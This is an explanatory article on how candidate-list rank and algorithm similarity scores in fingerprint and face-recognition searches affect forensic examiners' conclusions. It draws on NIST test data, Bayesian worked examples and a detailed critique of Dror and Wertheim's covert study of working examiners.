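# How candidate rank and algorithm match scores affect forensic examiners' decisions

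## How a database search produces a ranked list for an examiner

Police forces and forensic laboratories keep large databases of fingerprints and face photographs, which they search when a crime leaves a print or an image of an unknown person. The search software normally returns a candidate list, meaning the records most similar to the item searched. An examiner compares the candidates with that item and decides whether any of them comes from the same source. Each candidate has a rank, its place on the list, with rank 1 the most similar by the software's measure. The software also computes a similarity score for each candidate, and many systems display it. Examiners therefore often know how the software ordered the candidates before comparing them. Researchers have studied whether that knowledge changes the decision, by how much, and whether hiding it would help.

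Candidate lists were in use before computers searched fingerprints. By the early 1960s, the FBI's criminal file held prints from about 15 million people, most with ten rolled fingers each, and staff searched some 30,000 incoming cards against it every day. Punch-card sorters could narrow the search, but *Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS)*, by Moses, Higgins and colleagues, notes that a human still had to look at every card on the candidate list. Engineers at what is now the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied how the technicians worked and proposed a machine that would do something similar, finding the minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits in two, and comparing one print's minutiae with another's. The Automated Fingerprint Identification System, or AFIS, grew out of that work. The term now covers any software that searches a fingerprint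 against a database of recorded prints.

### From the scene to the list

A latent print is a fingerprint left at a scene, often partial or unclear, whose source is unknown. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes the usual steps before a search (Riemen manages the Dutch police's national system). Someone recovers the print as a lift, a photograph or a digital file, and an examiner judges whether it is good enough to search. If detectives already have a suspect with prints on file, the examiner compares those first, and launches a search only after excluding the suspect or failing to reach an opinion. So the person at the top of an AFIS list is often someone whom no other evidence has linked to the case.

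Before the search, the examiner usually turns the print upright and may tell the system which finger or part of the palm to search. The next step, encoding, records the features that the software will compare. The examiner can mark minutiae by hand, let the software mark them, or combine the two. A fully rolled print can contain 40 to 100 minutiae, but a smudged fragment has far fewer.

Hand marking matters less than it once did. Gibb and Riemen cite an earlier NIST test in which automatic encoding matched trained examiners, and a combination of the two may have worked best. Vendors now submit latent-print software to NIST's ongoing Evaluation of Latent Friction Ridge Technology (ELFT). NIST's *idemia+0008* (2026), a one-page summary for a product from the French company IDEMIA, reports that adding examiners' marks to the image did not improve the result on 285 FBI prints. In NIST's *ELFT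 Report Card* (2026), a product from the vendor Innovatrics failed to put the true source at rank 1 in 0.7% of searches on the same prints when it had the image, and in 21% when it had only the marks. The software either finds better minutiae than people mark or uses detail besides minutiae, so a high score may not reflect the points an examiner would count.

The software then compares the encoded print with every record, scores each comparison, sorts the records by score and keeps only those with the highest scores. The examiner reviews these candidates, typically the top 10 to 20. If none matches, the examiner may encode the print differently and search again.

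A face search works similarly. An officer or analyst picks a photograph of an unknown face, called the probe image, perhaps a still from a security camera. They sometimes edit it, then choose a database. The algorithm converts the face into a template, a set of numbers, without anyone marking features by hand, and compares it with the stored templates. As in AFIS, the algorithm scores and sorts the candidates and cuts off the list, and the analyst looks through the results.

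The list can be cut off at a fixed length, such as the top 10 or 100 candidates whatever their scores, or at a score threshold, which may leave no candidates. A threshold saves work but loses more true sources. NIST's *Evaluation of Latent Friction Ridge Technology (ELFT)* (2026) tested a product from the vendor ROC on a difficult set of prints. A list of 100 with no threshold left out the true source in 28% of searches. That figure rose to 50% with a threshold strict enough that, when the source was not in the database, only one search in a hundred returned a wrong candidate. This is a good reason for a fingerprint laboratory to prefer fixed lists, but a fixed list always has a record at rank 1, even when the person who left the print has never been fingerprinted.

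### What a similarity score measures

A similarity score is the number that the software gives to the resemblance between two images. A higher score means more support, by that algorithm's measure, for a common source, but each developer chooses the scale. NIST used 516 prints from solved FBI cases to find the score at which each product would wrongly return a candidate in 1% of searches where the true source was not in the database. That score was about 2.29 million for Innovatrics and 0.30 for ROC, while IDEMIA's scores run in the thousands. Simple rescaling cannot convert one product's scores into another's, because the algorithms weigh different features and spread their scores differently. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) likewise describes face recognition scores as native to each algorithm and not comparable between them.

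Even within one product, the same score can mean different things for different sets of prints. The Innovatrics threshold for that same 1% rate was 2.29 million on the FBI prints and 1.93 million on another set. If an examiner learns from one kind of casework that two million is a strong score, that may not hold for another kind.

The score measures how closely two images resemble each other, not the probability that they come from the same person. That probability also depends on how many other people resemble the print equally well and on whether the source is in the database. A "96%" displayed by a face system does not mean that 96 in 100 such candidates are the right person. *Exploring the Methodology and Utility of Standardized Latent Fingerprint Matcher Scoring* (Dvornychenko and Quinn, 2014) examined six ways of computing a common AFIS score, partly to reduce examiners' work in judging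 a list. Twelve years later, the products in NIST's tests still use their own scales.

### What the examiner sees

A fingerprint examiner typically sees the latent print beside one candidate's print and moves down the list in rank order, so the rank is obvious even without a printed number. The score, if shown, is usually just a number on the vendor's scale. Face systems vary more. Their lists can contain several hundred faces, often shown as a gallery that the analyst scans, and the score may appear as a percentage, a whole number, a decimal or a row of stars, or not at all. Agencies choose many of these settings. The percentage is the riskiest format because it looks like something a layperson already understands.

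### How often the true source comes out first

The candidate that truly comes from the same person as the latent print or probe image is the mate; every other candidate is a non-mate. A list is mate-present if it contains the mate and mate-absent if it does not. NIST's latent-print tests place one mate for each print among about 1.6 million other people and record how often the software fails to return it. These are the results for two products that NIST tested in mid-2026:

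| Prints searched | Searches | Innovatrics: mate not at rank 1 | Innovatrics: mate not in top 100 | ROC: mate not at rank 1 | ROC: mate not in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, solved cases | 516 | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| US Department of Defense | 5,257 | 3.0% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Nail to Nail research collection | 2,272 | 25.1% | 21.5% | 33.7% | 28.3% |

The Nail to Nail prints come from a US government research challenge on fingerprint capture. Certified examiners had judged every one of them suitable for an automated search, but the software still failed to rank the mate first in a quarter to a third of searches. The FBI prints look easier, and one likely reason for the gap between the top and bottom rows is selection. A print enters a set of solved cases only after somebody has found its source, so prints for which every search failed are left out. Ordinary casework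 probably lies somewhere between the two in difficulty, though NIST's figures cannot establish where.

Rank-1 hit rates also vary by product. On the 285 FBI prints in NIST's one-page summaries, IDEMIA's product had a rank-1 hit rate of 96.1%, tenth of 22 entries, compared with 99.3% for the best.

When a search returns the mate, it is nearly always at rank 1. In the Innovatrics searches of the Nail to Nail prints, the rates work out to 1,702 mates at rank 1, 49 at ranks 2 to 10 and 32 at ranks 11 to 100, with 489 not on the list. Rank 1 is therefore informative, and an examiner is unlikely to find a mate at rank 40. But all these searches had a mate in the database, which a laboratory can't assume.

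Poor images lower the rank-1 figure because they reduce the mate's score more than the best non-mate's score. A partial, smeared or overlapping print has fewer features that can agree with the mate's record, but among 1.6 million people there is usually a finger with a similar small patch of ridges. Poor reference prints have the same effect. Gibb and Riemen mention people who had burns, cuts or bandaged fingers when officers fingerprinted them.

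The best published figures for face searches are far better, but they come from better images. With good portraits, NIST (2019) found that the most accurate algorithms failed to rank the mate first in close to 0.1% of searches among 12 million people. For at least 5% of images, though, the mate often ranked first with a score too low to separate true matches from false ones, so a human had to decide. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) links the low error rates to mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. In the talk *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, Klare (2025) put the rank-1 rate at about 95% for searches between frontal and profile views among 1.6 million people. He works for ROC, so this is a vendor's figure. None of these figures measures how well a search works with a dim still from a shop camera.

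### Why a larger database yields closer non-matches

A close non-match is a non-mate that looks very like the searched print or face. Gibb and Riemen warn that growing databases expose examiners to more of them, and the arithmetic is easy to follow. Suppose that a randomly chosen stranger has a chance $p$ of resembling a given latent print at least as closely as some level $t$. In a database of $N$ strangers, treating them as independent, the chance that at least one reaches that level is

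$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If $p$ is one in a million, a database of 100,000 people has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such lookalike. The chance is about 80% with 1.6 million people and nearly 100% with 12 million, where about twelve lookalikes are expected. The software then sorts them to the top. In NIST's face tests, searches of larger galleries also tend to return higher scores. A close resemblance is therefore much less striking in the best match among 12 million people than in a suspect whom detectives found by other means, and examiners make more errors on such lookalike pairs.

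### Conclusions and errors

After comparing a candidate, a fingerprint examiner normally reaches one of three conclusions: identification (the two prints come from the same source), exclusion (they come from different sources), or inconclusive (the examiner can't decide). Face analysts often report a possible match for detectives to investigate, which is a weaker conclusion than an identification.

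The two errors that matter most for what follows are false identification, where the examiner decides that a non-mate is the source, and missed identification, where the examiner excludes the true mate or calls the comparison inconclusive. If the mate never reached the list, the search failed, and the examiner could correct that only by searching again.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates two reasons for such errors. Sensitivity is how well a person tells same from different. The criterion is how much similarity the person requires before saying "same". Imagine three examiners who each judge 100 mated and 100 non-mated pairs, with error counts invented for easy arithmetic. Examiner A says "same" to 84 of the mated pairs and 16 of the non-mated ones. Examiner B says it to 69 and 7. Examiner C says it to 93 and 7. If $H$ and $F$ are the shares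 of mated and non-mated pairs that draw the answer "same", and $z$ converts a share into its position on the standard normal curve, then

$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)],$$

where $d'$ measures sensitivity and $c$ the criterion. A and B both have a $d'$ of about 2. They discriminate equally well, and B simply demands more similarity ($c$ of about 0.5 against 0). C has a $d'$ of about 3 and really does discriminate better.

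If the label "rank 1" moved B to A's criterion, B would make 15 more correct identifications per hundred mated pairs and 9 more false identifications per hundred non-mated pairs. B's ability to tell prints apart would not change. Whether the trade is good depends on how many lists contain a mate and how harmful each kind of error is. When examiners can also answer "inconclusive", they have two criteria, one for identifying and one for excluding, and the display could move either one.

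The display of a candidate list could affect examiners in three ways, each of which needs different evidence. It could change how they work, which would show in the time they spend on each candidate and the point at which they stop looking. Both can shift while every conclusion stays the same. It could change their conclusions, which a researcher can test by presenting the same pair at different ranks, or with different scores, and counting the identifications, exclusions and inconclusives. It could also make their conclusions worse. Testing this requires pairs whose true source the researcher knows, and a count of both false identifications and false exclusions, because relying on rank 1 will often lead an examiner to the correct answer. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight in one's own judgment than it deserves, so evidence that examiners follow the list does not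 by itself establish this bias.

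## Why rank and score could change a decision, and when using them is sound

### How the work divides between examiner and software

An examiner who follows the candidate list may be reasoning well or badly, depending on what the software is good for. In *The Use of Technology in Human Expert Domains*, Dror and Mnookin (2010) took AFIS as a leading example of experts sharing mental work with machines. They distinguished three degrees of sharing. In the lightest, the machine only saves effort, as a calculator does. In the middle one, person and machine each do something the other can't, as when a doctor interprets an X-ray. In the heaviest, the machine in effect produces the result and the person plays a secondary role, as with a breath test for alcohol.

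Fingerprint searching fits the middle degree best. No examiner could compare a latent print with millions of records, so the software does the search, but it does not decide who left the print. Thompson, Black and colleagues (2017) noted in *Latent Fingerprint Examination*, a review for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, that developers had not designed these systems to decide whether two prints share a source, or to weigh the evidence that they do. Practitioners say, "Latent examiners make idents, not AFIS". But an examiner who relies heavily on rank moves towards the breath-test arrangement, with software that nobody built or tested for that job.

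Dror and Mnookin also argued that examiners had not adapted to getting candidates from database searches instead of detectives. Searches turn up closer non-matches, so examiners should require more resemblance before identifying anyone. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, found no guidance on this from the profession's standards group, its professional association or dozens of laboratories. If rank 1 also makes examiners more willing to identify a candidate, they may require less resemblance when they should require more.

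### How the list could change a decision

The simplest possible explanation is that people choosing among several options tend to favour the first, even when the order is random. Dror and Wertheim cite research on this, including studies of wine tasting and of the order of names on ballots. The finding may not carry over well to fingerprints, because a taster has no correct answer to find and usually has to prefer something, whereas an examiner can reject every candidate. If examiners do have this preference, shuffling the list would not remove it, because a shuffled list still has a first candidate.

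Reduced effort is a more obvious explanation. Examiners learn from experience that matches turn up at the top, so they may look less carefully at the fifteenth print than at the first. Dror and Wertheim's covert test of working examiners found shorter comparisons lower down the list. Dror and Wertheim left open whether low expectations reduce motivation or lead examiners to compare prints differently. Either would tend to make examiners miss identifications when the mate has a low rank.

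Examiners might also require less evidence to match a candidate with a high rank or score, for instance by putting a discrepancy down to smudging. Psychologists often model such decisions as a running total of evidence for or against a common source. The person says "same" when the total reaches an upper limit and "different" when it reaches a lower one. A high rank could start the total closer to the upper limit.

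The model shows when a head start matters. The natural unit for the total is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the candidate is the mate than if not. Put the limits at $+a$ and $-a$ and the starting point at $s$. If evidence arrives in small steps, the chance that a non-mate ends up at "same" is

$$\frac{e^{a+s}-1}{e^{2a}-1}.$$

With an invented head start of $s=1$, a hurried examiner with limits at 2 would falsely identify 36% of non-mates, compared with 12% without it. For a careful examiner with limits at 5, the rate would rise from 0.7% to 1.8%. Dror and Wertheim use models of this kind to explain why list position should matter most in quick comparisons. They also stress that a bias can be present without changing the conclusion, since the evidence may already be far past the limit. Thompson and colleagues likewise expect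 irrelevant information to have little effect on clear-cut prints and more on ambiguous ones.

Expectations can change what examiners see as well as how much evidence they require before deciding. In 2004, FBI examiners wrongly linked a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whose prints an AFIS search had returned. The US Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the examiners, having found as many as ten points of unusual similarity, began to "find" more features in the latent print because Mayfield's prints suggested them. The case is evidence that a strong candidate can alter an examiner's reading of the latent, but it doesn't show whether rank has that effect, because the resemblance was remarkable.

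Finally, examiners may defer to the machine. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), members of the public rated a face as more like the wanted man's when it carried a high score, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. An examiner who defers relies on the score instead of weighing the images, whereas one with a lowered criterion still weighs them but accepts weaker evidence of a match.

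An experiment can partly separate these five mechanisms by the errors they would add and the other traces they would leave:

| Mechanism | Error it would add | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the first option | False identifications at the top | The effect persists when examiners know the order is random |
| Less effort lower down | Missed identifications at low ranks | Short comparisons there, with more misses among the shortest |
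| Lower criterion for a favoured candidate | False identifications at rank 1, with fewer misses there | "Same" becomes more frequent for mates and non-mates alike |
| A changed reading of the latent print | False identifications that rest on features the latent does not contain | Examiners mark new features in the latent after seeing the candidate |
| Deference to the machine | The software's own errors | Conclusions follow the score even when the images clearly disagree |

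### Why rank deserves some weight

Dror and Wertheim acknowledge that the influence of rank may not be a fault, since rank may be valid and important information, and an examiner who concentrates on the highest-ranked candidates may work faster with no loss of accuracy. They thought it "far from clear" that laboratories should randomise the candidate list.

The case has grown stronger as the software has improved. In NIST's first test of this kind, in 2010, the best product searched 100,000 records and ranked the mate first for 66.7% of 1,114 latent prints. The Innovatrics and ROC products of 2026 roughly matched or beat that rate on the difficult Nail to Nail prints, searching a much larger database. The tests used different prints, so the comparison is rough, but all these rates are far better than chance.

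Unlike a detective's hunch, rank also comes from applying the same rule to every record, without information about a confession or an alibi. Thompson and colleagues describe experiments in which examiners were less likely to report a match after hearing that the suspect had a solid alibi. An examiner who refuses to consider rank has to assume, falsely, that the fifteenth candidate is as likely to be the source as the first.

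### A worked example

The weight that rank deserves can be calculated from how often the mate appears at each rank. In an invented example, a laboratory runs 1,000 searches, each returning 20 candidates. The mate is at rank 1 in 240 searches, spread evenly over ranks 2 to 20 in 30, and absent from the list in 730. A rank-1 candidate is therefore the mate 24% of the time, while a candidate at any one lower rank is the mate about 0.16% of the time.

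Now the examiner compares the images and finds agreement with a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Bayes' theorem combines this with what the examiner knew beforehand:

$$\text{odds after comparing} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{odds before comparing}.$$

At rank 1, the odds before comparing are 240 to 760, or 0.316. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 316 to 1, a probability of about 99.7%. Lower down, the odds before comparing are about 0.00158, and the same visual evidence gives 1.58 to 1, or 61%. Stronger and weaker visual evidence would give these results:

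| Likelihood ratio of the visual evidence | Probability of being the mate, rank 1 | Probability of being the mate, one lower rank |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96.9% | 13.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 99.97% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% | 99.9% |

Counting errors helps explain the 61%. An examiner who identifies every mate and wrongly identifies one non-mate in a thousand, at every rank, would make 240 correct identifications and, on average, less than one false one among the 1,000 rank-1 candidates. Among the 19,000 lower-ranked candidates, of whom 30 are mates, the same examiner would make 30 correct identifications and about 19 false ones.

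So an examiner who demands more agreement from a lower-ranked candidate is not necessarily biased. In this example, reaching a 99.7% chance that a lower-ranked candidate is the source takes visual evidence about 200 times as strong as at rank 1. Excluding the rank-1 candidate first helps only slightly, raising a lower candidate's chance from 0.16% to 0.21%. An examiner gives rank too much weight only if they adjust for it more than the hit rates justify or misread the ridges because of it.

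Examiners might hurry through the lower ranks because mates are rare there. About one in four comparisons at rank 1 involves a mate, against one in 633 at lower ranks. It is reasonable to spend more time on the first candidate, but 30 of the 270 mates on these lists (11%) are at the lower ranks, which examiners are tempted to skim.

A score can be more informative than a rank, because every list has a rank-1 candidate but only some have one with an exceptional score. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 220 of the 240 mates at rank 1 score above some threshold, and only 8 of the 760 non-mates at rank 1 do. A rank-1 candidate is then the mate 96% of the time if it scores above the threshold, and less than 3% of the time if it doesn't. An examiner who knows only the rank would give either candidate a 24% chance of being the mate. Using the score this way is sound only if the threshold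 was set using prints like those being searched.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The example is wrong to multiply the examiner's evidence by the software's, because the two aren't independent: both depend on much the same ridges. A non-mate reaches rank 1 because it resembles the latent print, so the examiner will find more agreement with it, on average, than with a random stranger's print.

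The correct likelihood ratio compares the mate with non-mates at the same rank, not with people in general. Suppose one random stranger in 1,000 would show the agreement the examiner found, but one in 20 of the non-mates the software ranks first would. The likelihood ratio at rank 1 is then 20 instead of 1,000, and the probability that the candidate is the mate falls from 99.7% to 86%. The likelihood ratio would also fall for lower-ranked candidates, because the software selected them from the whole database too. In the extreme case, where the examiner noticed nothing that the score did not already reflect, comparing the prints would add no information beyond the score.

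The overlap is greatest when the examiner marks the features for the search. The software then returns the records that best fit those marks, so the fit gives the examiner little new support. If the examiner has mistaken a crease for a ridge ending, the mistake affects both the search and the comparison. The overlap is not complete, though. Thompson and colleagues report that merging the scores of the two best AFIS products in a NIST test improved accuracy, which suggests that even two programs extract partly different information from a print. A person and a program probably differ more, which is also why human and machine scores are combined.

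Another difficulty is that the base rate, 24% in the example, depends on how many culprits are in the database, which can't be determined from NIST's accuracy figures. If only 5% of a laboratory's rank-1 candidates were mates, the likelihood ratio of 1,000 would give a 98% probability that the candidate is a mate instead of 99.7%, making an error about six times as likely.

Examiners also don't normally have a likelihood ratio to enter in the calculation. Thompson and colleagues found no scientific basis for estimating how many people's prints would agree with a latent print as well as the candidate's does. They judged the statistical models for this promising but not ready for court, and said it was unknown whether examiners can reliably estimate likelihood ratios by eye. An examiner who uses rank therefore does so by intuition. The example shows that some adjustment is right, but not that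 any particular examiner will make the correct one.

### Counting the software twice

Suppose a court hears that the software ranked the defendant first and that an examiner agrees. If the examiner did not know the rank, these are two pieces of evidence, though they overlap. If the examiner took the rank into account, the examiner's conclusion already includes it, and a court that adds the rank to that conclusion counts it twice.

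In the invented example, a candidate picked at random from the lists has odds of about 1 to 73 of being the mate, and being at rank 1 multiplies those odds by 23. An examiner who allows for the rank and then finds visual evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 arrives at odds of 316 to 1. A juror who mistakes that for the examiner's independent finding, and multiplies by 23 again for the rank, arrives at about 7,300 to 1.

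The juror cannot notice the problem if the examiner reports only a conclusion. Suppose an examiner says "identification" whenever the probability passes 99%. With the example's figures, and ignoring the overlap, this requires a likelihood ratio of about 313 at rank 1 and about 62,600 lower down the list. Two reports of "identification" could then rest on visual evidence that differs in strength by a factor of 200.

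This can happen even when no one is careless. In *Rational Bias in Forensic Science* (2010), the economists Whitman and Koppl imagined examiners who are flawless statisticians. Such an examiner takes into account the information police convey merely by submitting a suspect's sample for testing. The examiner's conclusion may be sensible, but it is no longer an independent source of information for jurors. Whitman and Koppl wrote about police submissions, not candidate lists, but a known rank raises the same difficulty. One of their remedies is to separate the test from its interpretation. Here, the examiner would record what the comparison shows before anyone combines it with the search result.

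### What the images show, and who the source is

Much of the disagreement about rank comes from confusing two kinds of opinion. The first is about the strength of the visual evidence, meaning how well the ridges agree and how often prints from different fingers would agree this well. The second is about who the source is, and it also depends on all other relevant information, including rank, the size of the database and any alibi. Moving a print from rank 1 to rank 15 changes the second opinion but should not change the first.

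The US National Commission on Forensic Science, a federal advisory body, took the view in 2015 that laboratories should "rely solely on task-relevant information". Rank is relevant to naming the source of a print, though not to describing the images, but a confession would also be relevant to naming the source, and few people want fingerprint examiners to weigh confessions. Laboratories can measure how often their rank-1 candidates turn out to be mates, and they can't do the same for confessions. That is a fair distinction, but it supports giving the court the hit rate, not including it in the examiner's conclusion without saying so.

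European guidelines already call for examiners to report a likelihood ratio, which limits their opinion to the evidence and leaves the question of source to the court. Thompson and colleagues also advised against "identification" and "match", because those words imply that only one person could have left the print. They proposed that examiners describe the agreement, state that nobody can determine how many other people might share it, and add, if true, that the agreement is greater than any they have seen between prints from different people.

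If the examiner reports only on the images, somebody else must allow for the search. A jury that hears "far greater agreement than I have ever seen" may not think to ask how many million records the software searched to find it. On the invented figures, an examiner who set the same standard at every rank and called the result an identification would be wrong in 19 of 49 lower-ranked cases. Examiners can safely leave rank out of the comparison only if someone takes it into account before anyone decides who left the print.

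Using rank is easier to justify in decisions that are explicitly about where to look. A laboratory can use it to decide which candidates get the most time, or whether to re-encode a print and search again. A face analyst who sends detectives a possible match is giving them a lead, and ignoring the software's ranking would make the leads worse. It becomes a problem if a detective then treats the system's top rank and the analyst's choice as two separate reasons to make an arrest.

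## The hidden test of list position on working fingerprint examiners

The main evidence that examiners follow the list comes from a covert test that Dror and Wertheim ran for the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department. They put doctored search results into the normal workload of 23 fingerprint examiners, who took them for real cases. Their 2011 report covers three experiments. The first changed only the mate's place on the list, and the other two altered the displayed scores or reshuffled lists. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) published the first experiment as a journal article, *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*.

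### What the examiners received

All 23 examiners did casework in forensic laboratories and could testify as experts, and 11 were certified by the International Association for Identification, their professional body. They received the test lists through the same software they logged in to remotely to compare prints on screen. Dror and Wertheim wanted secrecy because people who know they are in an experiment don't really believe its cover story, and an examiner who suspects that a researcher arranged the list has no reason to trust rank 1.

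The researchers chose 160 latent prints of medium or low quality, each with a known mate. They left out clear prints because context has more influence on the reading of a poor image. For each latent print, they used NIST's search software to find similar records in a NIST collection of just over 3,000 tenprint files, each holding one person's ten fingerprints. Half of the lists had 10 candidates and half had 20. The researchers then made five versions of every list, inserting the mate at one of four places or leaving it out:

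| Version | Mate's rank, 10 candidates | Mate's rank, 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 1 |
| High | 2 | 3 |
| Low | 8 | 15 |
| Bottom | 10 | 20 |
| Absent | none | none |

Each examiner was randomly assigned one version of the candidate list for each latent print. Each made 2,400 comparisons, for a total of 55,200 comparisons on 3,680 lists. Different examiners saw the same latent print and mate at different ranks, so a consistent difference in how they judged that pair can be attributed to the mate's rank. This is a major strength of the design, but it applies only to the mates.

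The examiners had to record an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive for every candidate, even after finding a match. Some agencies let examiners stop at the first identification. Gibb and Riemen also worry that if examiners find 95% of their hits at rank 1, they will pay less attention to the lower candidates or skip them. In this test, an examiner could look carelessly at the fifteenth candidate but could not skip it. The test may therefore understate the effect of position in laboratories that don't require a decision on every candidate.

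### Missed mates

The mate was on 1,832 of the lists, and the examiners missed it on 502 of them (27.4%). Dror and Wertheim published the share missed at each position but not the counts. Their percentages reproduce both totals exactly if 920 of the mates were at the top and 304 at each of the other three positions:

| Mate's position | Mates | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 920 | 241 | 26.2% |
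| High | 304 | 86 | 28.3% |
| Low | 304 | 95 | 31.3% |
| Bottom | 304 | 80 | 26.3% |

Dror and Wertheim found no main effect of position on these errors (p = .336). If position made no difference, chance alone would produce gaps at least this large about one time in three. List length had no detectable effect either (p = .919).

The examiners missed 26.2% of the mates at the top of the list and 28.6% of those lower down, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. If the comparisons are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for that gap runs from 1.7 points fewer misses lower down to 6.5 points more. The study is therefore too small to rule out that examiners miss a few more mates per hundred when they appear lower down, a difference that would matter to a laboratory. The interval does exclude anything close to the 15-point change in the invented example, where examiner B adopted examiner A's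 looser criterion.

The misses also don't rise steadily down the list. Examiners missed the bottom candidate as rarely as the top one, whereas they should have missed it most often if they lost interest as they went. Perhaps they make a last effort on the final candidate, or perhaps the differences between the four positions are noise.

The overall miss rate, 27.4%, is high. Of the 502 misses, the percentages imply that 273 were exclusions, or 14.9% of all mates. Gibb and Riemen cite a false-negative rate of 7.5% from the accuracy study by the FBI and the research organisation Noblis, and say that the Dutch police have seen similar rates. The researchers chose poor latent prints, which probably explains much of the difference. They also inserted every mate by hand, whether or not a search would have found it, so their lists may include mates that resemble the latent print less than those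 a real search returns. Dror and Wertheim themselves warn against reading the 27.4% as a general error rate.

### Longer comparisons at the top

Position had a much clearer effect on time. Examiners spent significantly longer comparing the mate when it was at the top than at any of the other three positions (p < .001 for the overall effect). They also spent longer on the mate in lists of 10 than in lists of 20, which is consistent with people putting less effort into each candidate when the list is longer.

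The recorded times for bottom candidates are too long because they include the time examiners spent pressing extra buttons to finalise and submit the batch. Examiners still spent more recorded time on the top candidate, so this flaw can't have created the difference between top and bottom, and probably shrank it. But it makes the apparent rise in time from the low position to the bottom one meaningless.

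A different problem, which Dror and Wertheim do not discuss, affects the top position. While comparing the first candidate, an examiner also has to study the latent print to find its clear areas, decide which way the ridges run and pick out features to look for. Much of that work is already done when they reach the second candidate. Dror and Wertheim describe no separate, timed step for studying the latent print before the candidates appeared, so the time recorded for rank 1 may have included this work.

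The times fit this explanation well. Examiners spent significantly less time on the mate at rank 2 or 3 than at rank 1, which is why Dror and Wertheim treated the three lower positions as one group in their later analysis. But examiners should also spend longer on the first candidate if they are adjusting their effort to the chance of a match. Because the two explanations predict much the same times, separating them would take a test in which examiners studied the latent print before seeing the list, or in which the first candidate shown was not the one the software ranked highest.

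Dror and Wertheim are right that examiners treated the same pair of prints differently depending on where it appeared in the candidate list. It is still unclear whether they did so because of what they believed about rank or because they had to examine the candidates in some order.

### Quick comparisons and misses

Position changed how long examiners took but not what they concluded, so Dror and Wertheim asked whether it affected conclusions only when examiners were quick. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with each factor. Examiners missed the mate more often in shorter comparisons, and the coefficient implies that doubling the time went with about 28% lower odds of a miss. When they added position to the model, its effect depended on how long the comparison took (p = .007 for the interaction). They base their claim that rank leads examiners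 to miss identifications on this interaction.

Dror and Wertheim don't give the unit of time in the model, but the figures make sense if they took natural logarithms of seconds. On that assumption, the fitted model predicts these shares of missed mates:

| Time spent on the mate | Missed at the top | Missed lower down |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 42% | 55% |
| 1 minute | 34% | 39% |
| 2 minutes | 30% | 30% |
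| 5 minutes | 24% | 20% |

Dror and Wertheim say the effect of position shrinks when examiners take longer. In the fitted model it disappears at a little over two minutes and then reverses, so after five minutes examiners are more likely to miss a mate at the top than lower down. The reversal may be partly an artefact, because the model assumes straight lines, and two straight lines with different slopes have to cross somewhere. But the near-equal totals of missed mates also suggest a reversal. If the top position had a clear advantage in quick comparisons and kept all of it in slow ones, examiners would have missed noticeably fewer mates there overall.

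The evidence for the interaction is also weaker, because the researchers assigned the positions at random but the examiners decided how long to look. A difficult pair might both take longer to compare and be more likely to produce a wrong answer. Examiners may also spend longer confirming a match than rejecting a pair after noticing a discrepancy, in which case the decision determines the time. Dror and Wertheim acknowledge that their data show a correlation, not a cause.

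Position also changed the comparison times, which creates a further difficulty. Suppose the first comparison normally includes a minute of studying the latent print. An examiner who finishes with the top candidate in 20 seconds has probably seen something obvious, such as an excellent match. At rank 8, 20-second comparisons are ordinary and include hard pairs as well as easy ones. Quick comparisons would then show fewer misses at the top than at rank 8, even if rank had no influence on examiners' judgment.

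The flawed times could also have strengthened or weakened the interaction. A third of the mates in the lower group were at the bottom of their lists, where the recorded time included submitting the batch. Dror and Wertheim do not report a version of the model without those times.

Reduced effort lower down the list would produce these results, but so would familiarity with the latent print. Dror and Wertheim write that spending less time on lower-ranked candidates increased the number of missed identifications. The only direct test of this claim, the comparison between positions, found a difference of 2.4 points that could easily be due to chance.

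### False identifications near the top

The examiners made 49 false identifications in about 53,400 comparisons with non-mates, a rate of 0.09%. These errors clustered at ranks 1 and 2. Each step down the list lowered the odds of a false identification by about 35% in lists of 10 and about 42% in lists of 20 (p < .001 for both).

The published coefficients can also be used to work out how the 49 errors were split between list lengths, because a fitted logistic regression reproduces the number of errors in its data. About 33 occurred in the lists of 10 and 16 in the lists of 20, although the longer lists contained twice as many comparisons. Dror and Wertheim do not explain this difference or report how many of the 23 examiners made the errors. If a few examiners made most of them, the significance tests exaggerate the certainty of the results, because they treat every comparison as independent.

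Many of the 49 may have been recording mistakes. Each list could contain only one mate, and the examiners knew this, but on some lists they recorded two or more identifications. Examiners told the researchers that the likely cause was double or triple clicking, or falling into a rhythm and pressing the identification button when they meant exclusion. This is plausible given the volume of work. Wertheim (2010), in *Human Factors in Large-Scale Biometric Systems*, had already studied human error among 19 certified examiners who made 146,388 such comparisons.

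Dror and Wertheim were uneasy about discarding these errors. In a 2006 training exercise, Wertheim and two colleagues had reported an error rate of 1.041% and attributed 1.007 percentage points of it to clerical mistakes, leaving 0.034%. The criminologist Simon Cole questioned that exclusion. An examiner may click the wrong button because the candidate's position on the list made them less attentive, and the effect of position was what the study was testing. So Dror and Wertheim ran the analysis with and without these errors. For the second version, they removed every false identification on a list where the examiner had recorded more than one identification. That removed 37 of the 49 false identifications and left 12, or 0.02%.

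The table shows the errors before and after, split by whether the mate was on the list. Dror and Wertheim state the totals and the figures for the 20-candidate lists, and the other figures are derived from their regression coefficients.

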